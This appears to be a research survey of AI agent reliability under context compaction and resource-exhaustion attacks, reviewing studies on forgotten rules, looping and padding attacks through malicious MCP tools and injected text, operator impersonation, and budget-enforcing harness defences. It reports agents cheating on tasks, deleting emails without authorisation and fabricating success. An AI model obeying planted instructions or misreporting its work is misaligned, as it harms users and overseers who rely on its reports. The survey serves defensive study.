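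These findings are compatible because the score measures only whether the finished program works. The agent can reread its files after each compaction, so it keeps its progress. Forgetting the rules doesn't lower the score unless someone checks for cheating separately, and might even raise it.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions, where users can add instructions as they go. Summaries kept 81% of them, far more than the 17% that Wang and colleagues reported, probably mainly because many of these instructions described what to build, and summaries lost only 6% of those. The summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

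The chance that an agent breaks a rule after compaction is

P(broken) = P(lost) × P(broken | lost) + P(kept) × P(broken | kept).

We can estimate each part from the studies.

| Setting | Rules lost | Broken when lost | Broken when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox (Wang and colleagues) | 75% | 37% | 8% |
| Workplace requests (Chen) | 78% | 38% | 0% |
| Rebuilding programs (Salle and colleagues) | 79% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
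| Real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 19% | 29% | 19% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Chen's row includes sessions under attack, the third counts each rule separately between one compaction and the next, and the last leaves out instructions that never became relevant again. Still, summaries lost about the same share of rules in the first three settings, while the chance that an agent broke a lost rule differed by a factor of about 60.

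Opportunity probably explains much of that difference. Chen's agents received a direct request to break the rule, and the inbox agent had a delete tool and a task about deletion. By contrast, an agent rebuilding a program can usually do its work without the internet.

In both of Salle and colleagues' settings, the difference between lost and kept rules could easily be due to chance. Compaction also can't explain most of Claude Opus 4.6's cheating, since in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction. Forcing an agent to compact is therefore most dangerous when only a standing rule keeps it from an action that its task already suggests. A company that monitors only task success would be unlikely to notice the broken rule.

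### Keeping rules outside the summary

Telling the summariser more firmly to keep the rules helps a little. When Wang and colleagues told it to preserve every lasting instruction, retention in the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

A separate rule extractor worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and lists any instructions it judges are meant to last. The harness attaches this list to every summary. The extractor kept 90–95% of rules in the three settings. In a test with two possible answers, it raised the share of answers that followed the rule from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to 93–96%. It took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

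The extractor takes rules only from the user's messages, so a stranger's web page can't easily add one to the list, but the extractor would also miss a company policy that the agent reads from a file. The results don't show how often it adds rules that the user never intended. Preserving a rule also doesn't always stop the agent from breaking it, as the 13 unauthorised deletions after a reminder show.

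Chen's defence, constraint pinning, stores the rules in a protected part of memory. The harness puts them back word for word after each compaction and checks that they are still there. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, with and without the two original attacks. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the history.

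Pinning requires a clear rule. Chen's benchmark supplies one, but Yue's rule was half a sentence in a chat message, so a harness like hers would first need something like the extractor to find it.

Pinning can also fail when an attacker impersonates the operator. Chen added a recent message, written as if from the operator, with rules to replace the pinned ones, and violations rose from 0% to 17%. When the pinned rules were labelled as impossible to override from within the conversation, the rate was 10%. With 60 sessions per condition, that is a drop from about ten violations to six, which could be chance. As with other planted text, the model can't reliably tell who wrote the update.

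Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that five coding harnesses don't preserve who said what when they summarise the context. In those harnesses, planted text appeared in the summary as the user's approval in 87–100% of tests, compared with 0% in four harnesses that keep speakers separate.

Chen concludes that genuine changes to the rules need to arrive through a channel outside the conversation. In many harnesses, the system message already partly serves this purpose, since it holds the operator's instructions and is left out of compaction. Chen's tests found no loss for rules placed there, while violations rose by 50 points for rules in a user's message and 45 for rules in a memory entry. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file that survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. That should help as long as the harness reloads the file each time.

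For actions that are hard to undo, the harness can enforce the rule. If the delete tool runs only after the user presses a button, the emails won't be deleted without approval, even if the agent no longer has the instruction to ask first.

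## Tool loops, repeated errors and oversized tool outputs

Because the model rereads its whole history at every call, an attacker can use up a lot of tokens with a short tool result that leads to another call. Suppose the inbox assistant has 20,000 tokens of history, and a tool returns a one-line request to try again. If this causes ten extra calls, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, those calls read 10 × 20,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 245,000 tokens, more than four-fifths of which come from rereading the original history.

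### Tasks completed at a higher cost

Some legitimate tools need several calls, for example to log in or to fetch a long list page by page. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that imitates such a tool. The attacker runs a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the agent calls the tool, the server withholds the result and requires another call containing a long list of numbers. If the agent shortens the list, it has to try again. The server returns the real result after a set number of valid calls.

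The tests covered six open models from 2024 and 2025 and 464 requests, each of which needed only one tool. The attack raised average output to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per request. The largest increase, 658×, came from a model that normally wrote only 87 tokens, and the smallest, 65×, from one that normally wrote about 1,300. The 658× increase therefore depends as much on how brief the model usually was as on the attack. The attack also slowed other work on the same machines to about half its normal speed.

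Averaged over models and benchmarks, the agents completed about 93% of requests without the attack and 84% under it. But the 84% includes only runs in which the agent both went through the long procedure and answered correctly. A correct answer after a shorter exchange would count as a failure, so accuracy fell by at most about nine points. The test also requires little judgment, because the agent only has to use the result once the server returns it.

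In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on a real installation of OpenClaw, the agent from the inbox incident. They hid it in a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that users can install. Input tokens rose by 2.7× to 16.4×, depending on the model and the strength of the attack. The models often wrote short scripts to produce the lists, which kept their output low but didn't stop the rereading. At the strongest setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 218,697 tokens, compared with 13,337 for a normal request, but wrote only 1,273. About 91% of the input came from a cache, which can make rereading cheaper but doesn't free any space in the context window.

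The agent returned the expected result in eight of the nine combinations of model and attack strength. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the strongest setting, where the harness compacted the history and the agent never delivered the result. The study doesn't test whether the compaction caused the failure.

An attacker can also lengthen a task by rewording it. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) reworded users' questions so that they kept their meaning but led the agent to call more tools. The attacker has to control the question itself, which someone who only controls a web page can't do. Across six mostly small models and 1,775 questions, the attack added an average of about one to four tool calls. Li and Wang report accuracy for two of the models in four agent frameworks, where it changed by between −2.6 and +0.9 points.

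A fourth attack delays the agent's decision to stop. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text suggesting that a finished task was incomplete, for example by inventing a progress score. On 60 research-style tasks, eight agents took an average of 3.57 times as many steps, and up to 25 times as many. Tasks with a clear end, such as maths problems, were harder to prolong. The agents misjudged whether they had finished, but the study used simulated tools and didn't score the answers, so it doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

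### Tasks abandoned

Loops can also leave the user with no result. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 malicious tools to the 44 that a coding agent already had. Some of these required the agent to repeat text, some sent it back to an earlier stage of its work, and others added irrelevant subtasks. Each call looked normal on its own, but together the calls formed a loop.

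Average token use rose by between 5.5× and 142.4× across five models. Every model had solved the same problems in an ordinary installation, but several attacked runs never ended by themselves. The researchers had to stop those runs, which produced no output. The user would notice this loss of availability.

The best-known study of this kind, *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), extended the user's command with an instruction to repeat the previous action. In 144 simulated tasks, the failure rate rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, and the agents reported their own success or failure, which people only spot-checked.

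The attack was much weaker when it came from a third party. An instruction to loop planted in an email worked on a Gmail agent in 20% of tests, while a similar instruction in a data file never worked on a spreadsheet-analysis agent. The length of the planted text made little difference. These agents seem to have failed because they obeyed an instruction, which then led to the wasted calls.

An attacker can also try to start a loop with false errors, since retrying after a temporary error is usually sensible, but many agents don't retry. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six mid-sized open models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents with many tools, describes GPT-5 giving up on tasks too early after such errors and calls this "polite surrender". False errors may therefore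 make an agent fail early, using few resources, instead of starting a long loop.

### Loops without an attacker

Ordinary programming mistakes can leave an agent stuck in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. The scanner flagged 74 loops, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

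In one case, a planner asks the model for a plan until the reply has the right format. The code discards the formatting errors and never counts the attempts. In another, an assistant asks the model again whenever its reply is empty, and adds a correction to the history each time. Some of the attacks on DeepSeek-R1 described earlier made it return empty replies, so an attacker might be able to trigger this kind of loop.

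All 68 loops lacked a firm limit. In 26 of them, the model's output determined when the loop stopped. Many of the frameworks let developers set a maximum number of steps, but developers sometimes leave it out or apply it to an inner loop and leave the outer loop unlimited. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the loops could run up costs and 19 could fill the context window. They reached these conclusions by reading code, so the study doesn't measure how often the loops occur in use or what the agents decide while stuck.

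### Tasks done wrongly

The strongest evidence of wrong answers comes from a second experiment by Lee and colleagues, who added the same 14 malicious tools to a general-purpose agent's 100 ordinary ones. The table shows the change in accuracy and the increase in tokens on competition maths, hard science questions and programming.

| Model | Maths | Tokens | Science | Tokens | Programming | Tokens |
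|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% to 37% | 1.0× | 73% to 65% | 2.7× | 20% to 18% | 2.8× |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80% to 70% | 5.6× | 57% to 53% | 10.8× | 77% to 57% | 8.6× |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 63% to 27% | 3.8× | 70% to 65% | 4.7× | 61% to 52% | 2.7× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 20% to 23% | 3.1× | 47% to 48% | 2.5× | 30% to 3% | 7.0× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% to 23% | 9.0× | 70% to 27% | 4.0× | 32% to 7% | 4.6× |
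| GLM-4.7 | 40% to 60% | 2.7× | 59% to 54% | 10.8× | 41% to 9% | 14.6× |

Some of these losses are far too large to be chance, but they don't follow the token counts. Kimi lost nearly half of its correct maths answers while using only 4% more tokens. MiniMax used almost eleven times as many tokens on the science questions but lost less than four points. GLM's maths score rose by six problems out of 30, which could easily be luck.

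Kimi's result is hard to explain by exhaustion, since Kimi used hardly any extra resources. The malicious tools may have led it to spend its usual effort on the wrong things, or to revise a solution that was already right. The study lacks a matched control, which would add 14 tools with similar descriptions that return a harmless reply after one call.

According to the paper, each result is an average of five runs, but every maths score is a whole number of problems out of 30. Averages of five runs would rarely all be whole numbers, so the scores may come from single runs.

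A tool may also report an error after an action has succeeded, perhaps because the connection dropped before the confirmation arrived. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes how an agent that retries can perform the action twice. The inbox assistant, for example, might forward the same message five times. The paper proposes checking whether the action has already taken effect before trying again. An attacker who controls a tool could exploit this weakness by reporting failure after every success, although false results from the tool could mislead the agent without any retries.

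Zhang and colleagues also planted instructions to perform an irrelevant action. When sent by email, these instructions worked on the Gmail agent in 60% of tests. This was ordinary prompt injection, because no resource had run out.

### Worse judgment or an exhausted step limit

A benchmark usually gives a failed task the same score whether the agent chose badly or ran out of calls while doing everything right. The difference matters to operators because raising the call limit can fix only the second problem.

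DeepSeek's science score fell from 70% to 26.90%, which is close to guessing on four-option questions, but it's hard to tell whether its reasoning got worse. In a repeat of the experiment that suppressed words such as "wait" in the models' reasoning, DeepSeek and Kimi both scored exactly 26.90%. The three identical scores could mean that the agents mostly gave no usable answer and the scoring program filled in the same option every time. The fall from 70% would then reflect missing answers, not the quality of DeepSeek's reasoning. This is only a guess, but the paper's accuracy tables don't separate missing answers from wrong ones, so we can't rule it out from them.

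Li and Wang report that, with a maximum of 15 tool calls, the attack raised the share of Qwen2-VL-7B's runs that hit the limit by 26.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Accuracy would have fallen by about 12 points if those additional runs had normally been right 47% of the time, like the rest, and hitting the limit had made them all wrong. Either the agent could still answer from what it had gathered, or the attack mostly prolonged runs on questions the agent would have got wrong anyway.

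They also raised the limit to 40 calls, and the increase in runs that hit it was still 24.2 points. Most of these agents were going to use every call they were given, so a few more wouldn't have let them finish. Zhou and colleagues saw much the same when they varied the limits in tests of their own attack.

The simplest useful measurement would be to record whether the agent answered, gave up early, reached a limit or hit an error in each run. Researchers could then take the tasks the agent finished both with and without the attack and compare its accuracy under the two conditions. Leaving out the unfinished runs altogether would be misleading, because the remaining tasks are probably easier.

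A better experiment would save a copy of the agent just after a loop and continue it in several ways. Suppose the agent normally completes 80% of tasks, but only 50% after a loop:

- If a fresh allowance of calls restores the rate to 78%, the step limit caused most of the loss.
- If the agent keeps its reduced allowance and recovers when the researchers delete the loop from its history, something in that history was distorting its choices.
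- If neutral text of the same length does as much damage as the loop, the cause is length, and not the errors or instructions in it.

None of the attack studies here ran this experiment. OTora, the slowdown attack on shopping agents, gives some reason to expect that the first explanation will often be right, because the agents it targeted kept their accuracy over much longer runs when nothing cut them off.

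### What repeated errors do to later choices

The best evidence on false reports suggests that an agent is less likely to falsely claim success after a long run of failures. One might expect the agent to behave worse, for example by skipping a check or claiming success to end the task.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a small web server, and made one of the tools fail in a controlled way. Some failures were obvious, such as denied access, while others returned damaged or incomplete data that looked fine. Of the 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended with a false answer stated as fact. The table covers faults that retrying couldn't fix, sorted by how often the agent repeated a visibly failing call.

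| Repeats | Runs | False answer | Admitted failure or gave no result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| 2 | 84 | 12% | 69% | 19% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7% | 82% | 11% |

Agents that kept hitting the same error rarely solved the task, but they also rarely lied about it. Their honesty depended on whether they could see that something had gone wrong, not on how often the error repeated. Damaged data arrives without an error message, so runs with damaged data mostly fall into the first row, and they produce the most false answers. When access was plainly refused, the rate of false answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

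The runs were also limited to 20 steps, and a loop of several hundred calls might have effects that this test would miss.

Woo and colleagues cite an experiment on very small models in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. A plain description of what had gone wrong removed about three-quarters of that effect. Deleting the record can also lead to repeats, because the model then has no reason to avoid the call. In Woo and colleagues' own tests, Llama models often kept going after an error they couldn't fix if the failed call was missing from the history. A harness that drops old errors to save space could therefore restart a loop that the agent had already left.

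There is little evidence that looping attacks impair an agent after the loop ends. Zhang and colleagues gave agents ten new instructions with a successful looping attack still in their history, and the agents carried out all ten normally. The test was very small, used old models, and didn't check whether agents still followed standing rules, so we don't know whether, after fifty failed searches, the inbox assistant would still ask before deleting anything.

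In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, tool results that were cut short or otherwise degraded led to false answers in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. One agent added up only half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents usually accepted such data without repeating the call or mentioning a problem.

An oversized tool output could produce the same error. Harnesses often limit the size of each result, as Bounded Autonomy proposes, and an attacker who pads a result with junk can push the important part past the limit. The inbox assistant might then see 50 of 120 messages and report that it had checked them all. This would be a loss of judgment caused by a limited resource, but none of these studies tested it as an attack. A clear notice that the result is incomplete should help, since agents handled visible failures much more honestly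 than hidden ones.

When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning, false answers rose by 8.3 points, so hidden faults might do more harm if an attack also used up the agent's reasoning tokens. A second model that watched for errors, together with code that compared the final answer with the tool results, cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%.

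## Token budgets enforced from outside the agent

A harness can end a loop or reject an oversized tool result even if the model hasn't detected a problem. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an attacker's text can't bypass them by manipulating the agent. But the limits don't take the task into account, so they may stop an agent that is working well.

### What simple limits stop and what they break

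| Limit | What it stops | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call | Very long reasoning or answers | Reasoning that hasn't reached an answer yet |
| Number of steps | Loops of cheap calls | Legitimate tasks with many steps |
| Size of each tool result | One huge page or file | Answers that depend on the missing part |
| Total spending | Any mix of these, eventually | Expensive tasks that are nearly finished |

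*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested limits like these against an attacker who controls a tool the agent already uses. The tool returns padded pages, each with an instruction to fetch the next. On models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, attacked sessions cost up to $3.40 at list prices, while normal ones cost at most $0.025. The paper's headline figure of 14,293× is the ratio of all the input in a session to the input to its first call, a ratio that reached 209× in one normal session.

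Researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against limits on prompt size, prompt growth between calls, the number of tool calls and total spending. The limits stopped every attack at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. Because recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, the researchers also constructed seven sequences with full knowledge of the limits, most of them designed to evade the growth limit. The most expensive cost $0.105 before another limit stopped it.

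The limits on steps and spending also interrupted normal work. A limit of five tool-using turns in a row stopped all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8–12 steps. When the turn limit applied only if the context was growing suspiciously fast, it stopped none of them, but the spending limit still stopped seven.

In another test, an agent with a fixed budget of $0.10 finished 13 of 24 tasks. It finished 22 when the harness released up to $0.16 as it confirmed progress. Under the fixed budget, nine tasks ran out of money after passing nine of their ten milestones, which shows that a budget a few cents too low can waste nearly everything spent so far. The test doesn't show that checking progress helped, because the second agent also had more money.

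Time limits can have a similar effect. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, gave a model 50 logic puzzles. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% with medium reasoning effort and a 90-second limit. But 26% of the runs timed out under the shorter limit, compared with 10% under the longer one. The gaps in success and in timeouts are both 16 percentage points, so the model may have been equally accurate on the runs it finished.

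A harness can also save tokens by deleting old tool results, but agents often need them. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on two providers, using 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. With deletion, agents succeeded on only 2 of the tasks with each provider. When ordinary code replaced the old results with short lists of facts, they succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

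Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them offer limits on iterations and time, and at least partial limits on tokens.

### Checking the cost before the call

A harness usually gets a model call's token count only after the call ends. If it stops the agent once usage passes the budget, the last call may already have pushed the total well over the limit. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 before the harness stopped it.

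The alternative is to reserve the most that the next call could cost, and refuse the call if the budget can't cover it. This wastes some of the budget, because most calls cost much less than their maximum. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 real cases of agents overspending and built a tool that reserves money this way. By default, the tool reserved four to six times what calls actually cost.

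Reservations can also fail when several agents share a budget. If two agents check the balance at the same moment, each may find enough money for its next call, even though the two calls together exceed the budget. In Khan's tests, a version with this flaw overspent in all 30 trials, while versions that checked and deducted in a single step never overspent.

Even a careful reservation fails if the maximum it assumes is too low. Khan warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover. An attack that lengthens hidden reasoning could then cost more than the harness reserved.

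### How Bounded Autonomy controls a task

Bounded Autonomy, which Chen and colleagues proposed in November 2026, combines reservations with checks on the agent's progress. Before the agent starts, the harness loads a fixed graph of subtasks that shows which must come first. For the inbox assistant, the subtasks might be to list the newsletters, get the user's approval and then archive the approved messages. Each subtask has its own permitted tools, token budget and test for completion.

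The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add or change subtasks. Otherwise, an attacker could persuade it to create new subtasks, each with its own budget.

The harness checks the real state of the system to determine whether a subtask is complete, ignoring claims of success from the agent or a tool. It checks the mailbox to confirm that the approved messages are in the archive. If the check passes, the harness issues a certificate for that subtask, which allows the next one to begin.

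When a subtask finishes, the harness replaces its history, including any padding an attacker added, with a short record that ordinary code fills in from fixed fields. If the record is too long, the harness stops instead of cutting a permission or an unfinished duty. Like constraint pinning, this avoids relying on a model-written summary to preserve important rules.

### Setting a budget from normal runs

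To set the budgets, Chen and colleagues first ran the agent on training tasks with no attacker. If call *j* has a maximum cost of *q*ⱼ and an actual cost of *c*ⱼ, a subtask needs a starting budget of

*Y* = the largest value, over all calls *j*, of (*c*₁ + … + *c*ⱼ₋₁ + *q*ⱼ).

In words, the budget must always cover what the agent has already spent plus the most that its next call could cost.

The estimate is the 95th percentile, across training tasks, of each task's highest *Y*, adjusted using held-out tasks. Each subtask gets this estimate or the most tokens its first call could use, whichever is larger, plus 2%. A subtask doesn't get a second budget if it is retried, restarted or renamed.

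Using the highest *Y* from each task avoids interrupting too many normal runs. If a task had six subtasks and each had an independent 5% chance of running out of tokens, about 26% of normal tasks (1 − 0.95⁶) would be interrupted. But easy subtasks then get roughly the same budget as the hardest ones, which leaves an attacker more tokens to waste.

It isn't clear how the researchers set some of these budgets. Their rule treats a failed training task as needing an infinite budget, and it gives no estimate if the cut-off falls on such a task. With 23 airline training tasks, the agent would have to complete all 23 for the rule to give an estimate. The smallest domain has only three tasks, which is too few for the rule to produce one. The paper reports results for both domains without explaining this.

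### Following one subtask through the accounts

Every model and tool call passes through a gateway, a checkpoint inside the harness. The gateway reserves the most tokens a model call could use, sends the call, records how many tokens it used and returns the rest to the account they came from. It then checks the result before releasing it to the agent.

At every moment, the accounts must satisfy

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*(subtasks) + *A*(unassigned) + *A*(recovery).

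Here *H* is the cap for the whole task, *S* is what the agent has spent, and *P* is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress. The three *A* terms are unspent tokens in the subtask budgets, in the general pool and in a reserve for recovering from interruptions. Calls move tokens between these accounts but never create any. Since no account can fall below zero, *S* can never exceed *H*.

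Suppose the inbox assistant has a cap of 400,000 tokens, with 40,000 of them in the recovery pool. The harness gives the archiving subtask a budget of 51,000. The first call has 10,000 input tokens and may write up to 16,000, so the gateway reserves 26,000, but the call uses 11,000.

A tool result then adds 20,000 tokens of an attacker's padding. The next call would have 31,000 input tokens and could use up to 47,000 in total, but only 40,000 remain in the budget. The gateway rejects the call, so the model never reads the padding.

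The harness now starts a recovery attempt. It rebuilds the history from facts it has confirmed, leaves out the suspicious result and takes the tokens for further calls from the recovery pool. Two calls, using 10,000 and 11,000 tokens, finish the archiving.

| Moment | Spent | Reserved | Subtask | Unassigned | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask begins | 0 | 0 | 51,000 | 309,000 | 40,000 |
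| First call in progress | 0 | 26,000 | 25,000 | 309,000 | 40,000 |
| First call finished | 11,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 309,000 | 40,000 |
| Recovery finished | 32,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 309,000 | 19,000 |

Each row adds up to 400,000 tokens. The recovery pool still holds 19,000, but 16,000 would have to cover the next call's possible output. That leaves 3,000 for input, so a second interruption would probably end the task.

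If a call doesn't fit in the remaining budget, the harness must refuse it rather than lower its output limit, so the agent doesn't act on reasoning cut short by a nearly empty budget. A decoy problem could still use up all 16,000 output tokens in one call, and Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks that lengthen reasoning.

### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues ran the tests with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to handle requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. The undefended agent received the same graph of subtasks as the defended one, so the comparison measures the effect of the budgets, checks and recovery alone.

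They tried three attacks at four strengths each:

- Adding up to four messages of 128 KiB to the agent's context, with instructions to keep complete records.
- Padding one tool result with up to 512 KiB of repeated text.
- Replacing up to four tool calls with false timeout errors that told the agent to try again.

The table shows Qwen's results with no attack and at the highest strength of each attack.

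| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Success, undefended to defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% to 76% |
| Added messages | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% to 43% |
| Padded tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% to 48% |

The defence works best against a single huge tool result, where it cuts token use by 77%. It saves much less when the attacker sends false timeouts, because these add few tokens.

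Under the heaviest context attack, the defended agent completed about 18 fewer tasks than the undefended one. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is roughly 2 to 26 points, so the loss is probably real. The five-point gain under false timeouts is about six tasks and could easily be due to chance. With DeepSeek, the defended agent did worse than the undefended one under each of the three attacks at its highest strength.

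The limit on recovery attempts may explain the drop under the context attack. At the attack's highest strength, the attacker can add four messages, but the harness allows only three recovery attempts per task. At the three lower strengths, the defended agent did about as well as the undefended one or slightly better. This is a guess, and raising the limit to four attempts would test it.

Without defenses, token use was also a poor guide to lost success. False timeouts raised Qwen's token use by only 22% but cut its success from 76% to 43%. Padded tool results raised token use as much as fivefold, yet success averaged about 66% across the four attack strengths. The false timeouts prevented tools from running, so the agent may have given up or left an action undone without running short of any resource.

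The context attack isn't clear evidence of exhaustion either, because it adds instructions as well as length. The harness also presents the added text as a message from the user, which an attacker who controls only a web page couldn't do. A matched control would put neutral text of the same length in a tool result.

### Why recovery matters

Budgets without recovery make the defended agent much worse. The table gives Qwen's success rate across all four strengths of each attack.

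| Attack | Without recovery | With recovery | Interrupted subtasks rescued | Recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added messages | 21% | 58% | 77% | 39% |
| Padded tool result | 23% | 64% | 81% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 59% | 32% |

The undefended agent finished about 66% of tasks when a tool result was padded, but a strict budget with no recovery would reduce that to 23%. The budget would save the operator tokens but could turn a cost attack into an availability attack, because the attacker could stop most tasks with a single oversized page.

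Recovery could become a way to waste tokens if the agent received new ones after every interruption. Bounded Autonomy avoids this by reserving 10% of the cap for recovery at the start and never refilling that reserve. All subtasks share the reserve and the three attempts. Before a retry, the harness checks whether the interrupted action has already taken effect, so the agent doesn't send the same refund twice.

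Engineers have long limited retries in web services for similar reasons. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter on how Google runs its systems, describes a limit of three attempts per request. In a severe overload, that limit alone would let traffic grow to almost three times normal. Google's systems also stop retrying when retries reach 10% of a client's requests, which keeps traffic to about 1.1 times normal.

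An interrupted agent gets both more tokens and a clean history without the attacker's text, so the success rates don't show which of these helps it recover. Giving some agents only the tokens and others only the clean history would separate the effects. If the clean history matters most, a larger budget would be a poor substitute.

### Bounded cost and good decisions

The accounting rule guarantees that the agent won't use more tokens than its cap allows, but not that it will make good decisions within that cap. A tighter cap also leaves fewer tokens for checking facts or recovering from a mistake.

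Chen and colleagues count a task as failed whether the agent stopped or did something wrong, so unfinished tasks could account for most of the drop from 57% to 43%. The defended agent might have made fewer harmful mistakes.

The operator also has to choose the cap. Chen and colleagues set it separately for each model and domain using validation tasks, but they don't report how success changes with a higher or lower cap. An operator would want that information, since a slightly larger cap might let the agent complete many more tasks with few extra tokens.

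### What the defence assumes

Bounded Autonomy suits services that handle the same kinds of request many times, such as an airline's help desk. It depends on several conditions:

- The attacker can't tamper with the harness or get around the gateway. The model provider must also enforce output limits and report usage correctly. If a call costs more than its reservation, the harness stops the task, but it can't undo the spending.
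- The operator knows the tasks in advance. Someone has to write the graph of subtasks and collect normal runs to set the budgets. The study used 354 tasks for training and 88 for choosing settings.
- The harness can check each outcome. It can look up whether a flight has been cancelled, but it can't look up whether a research report is sound.

The inbox assistant only partly meets these conditions. The harness can confirm that a message is in the archive and that the user approved the move, but it has no database of which emails are newsletters. If the assistant puts the bank's letters on the list and the user approves without looking closely, every later check will pass.

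None of the attacks adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew the budgets could waste tokens in every subtask, stopping just short of triggering an interruption. Total use would stay below the cap, but the agent would have few tokens left to recover from an ordinary mistake.

### Microsoft's TokenOps

TokenOps, an open-source system from Microsoft, controls the cost of a whole run without needing a graph of subtasks. Developers wrap their existing model and tool calls in its software, which gives each run an ID and counts every call with that ID against one budget. A monthly cap on an account can't control the cost of a single run, because it may take effect only after a runaway task has finished.

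TokenOps has ten policies, including limits on steps, tool results, simultaneous calls and total cost, and a check for repeated actions that produce the same result. It usually tries to steer the agent before stopping it. For example, at about 80% of the budget, it can switch to a cheaper model and add an instruction to "answer from what you have".

An early version had a bug that could affect any system with several agents. A research agent and a summarising agent shared a $2 budget, but each counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 without either count exceeding the limit. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger. By default, though, each process still reads a local copy and updates the ledger after a call. A stricter setting checks the ledger before every call, which adds a short delay.

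In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the budget rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft says the baseline had no controls, but two of its engineers, Chawla and Koul (2026), describe the baseline for completed runs as simple throttling in *FinOps for AI Agents*, their talk about the same system. Until the baseline is clear, the figures can't show how much TokenOps improves on an ordinary limit.

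Success here also means only that a run finished within budget, so a wrong answer would count as a success if it stayed under the limit, and an excellent answer from an uncontrolled run would count as a failure if it went over. Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The trials also didn't test the caps against attackers.

Steering could even help an attacker, because a cheaper model may be easier to mislead, as Luna Decisions was on poisoned pages. Microsoft doesn't report whether this happens in steered runs.

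Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, similarly recommends enforcing budgets outside the agent, with separate limits for each cycle, task and day. It suggests slowing an agent down as the daily budget runs low, instead of stopping it at once. It also recommends triggering summarisation when the context nears the model's limit, but this could make the agent lose standing rules unless the harness stores them separately.

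## Agents that track and plan their own budget

Unlike an external limit, an agent that tracked its own budget could spend more on the steps that matter and skip the rest.

### When more thinking is worth the cost

The theory of rational metareasoning, which Russell and Wefald set out in 1991, treats thinking as an action with a price. An agent should keep thinking only while it expects a better decision to be worth more than the time or energy it uses. For a single computation *c*, the value of computation is

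VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max *U*(*a* | *b*′)] − max *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*).

Here *b* is the agent's current belief, *b*′ is its belief after the computation, and *U* is how good it expects an action *a* to be. The first term is the expected value of the best action after thinking, and the second is the value of the best action now. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the agent should stop thinking and act if no computation has a positive value.

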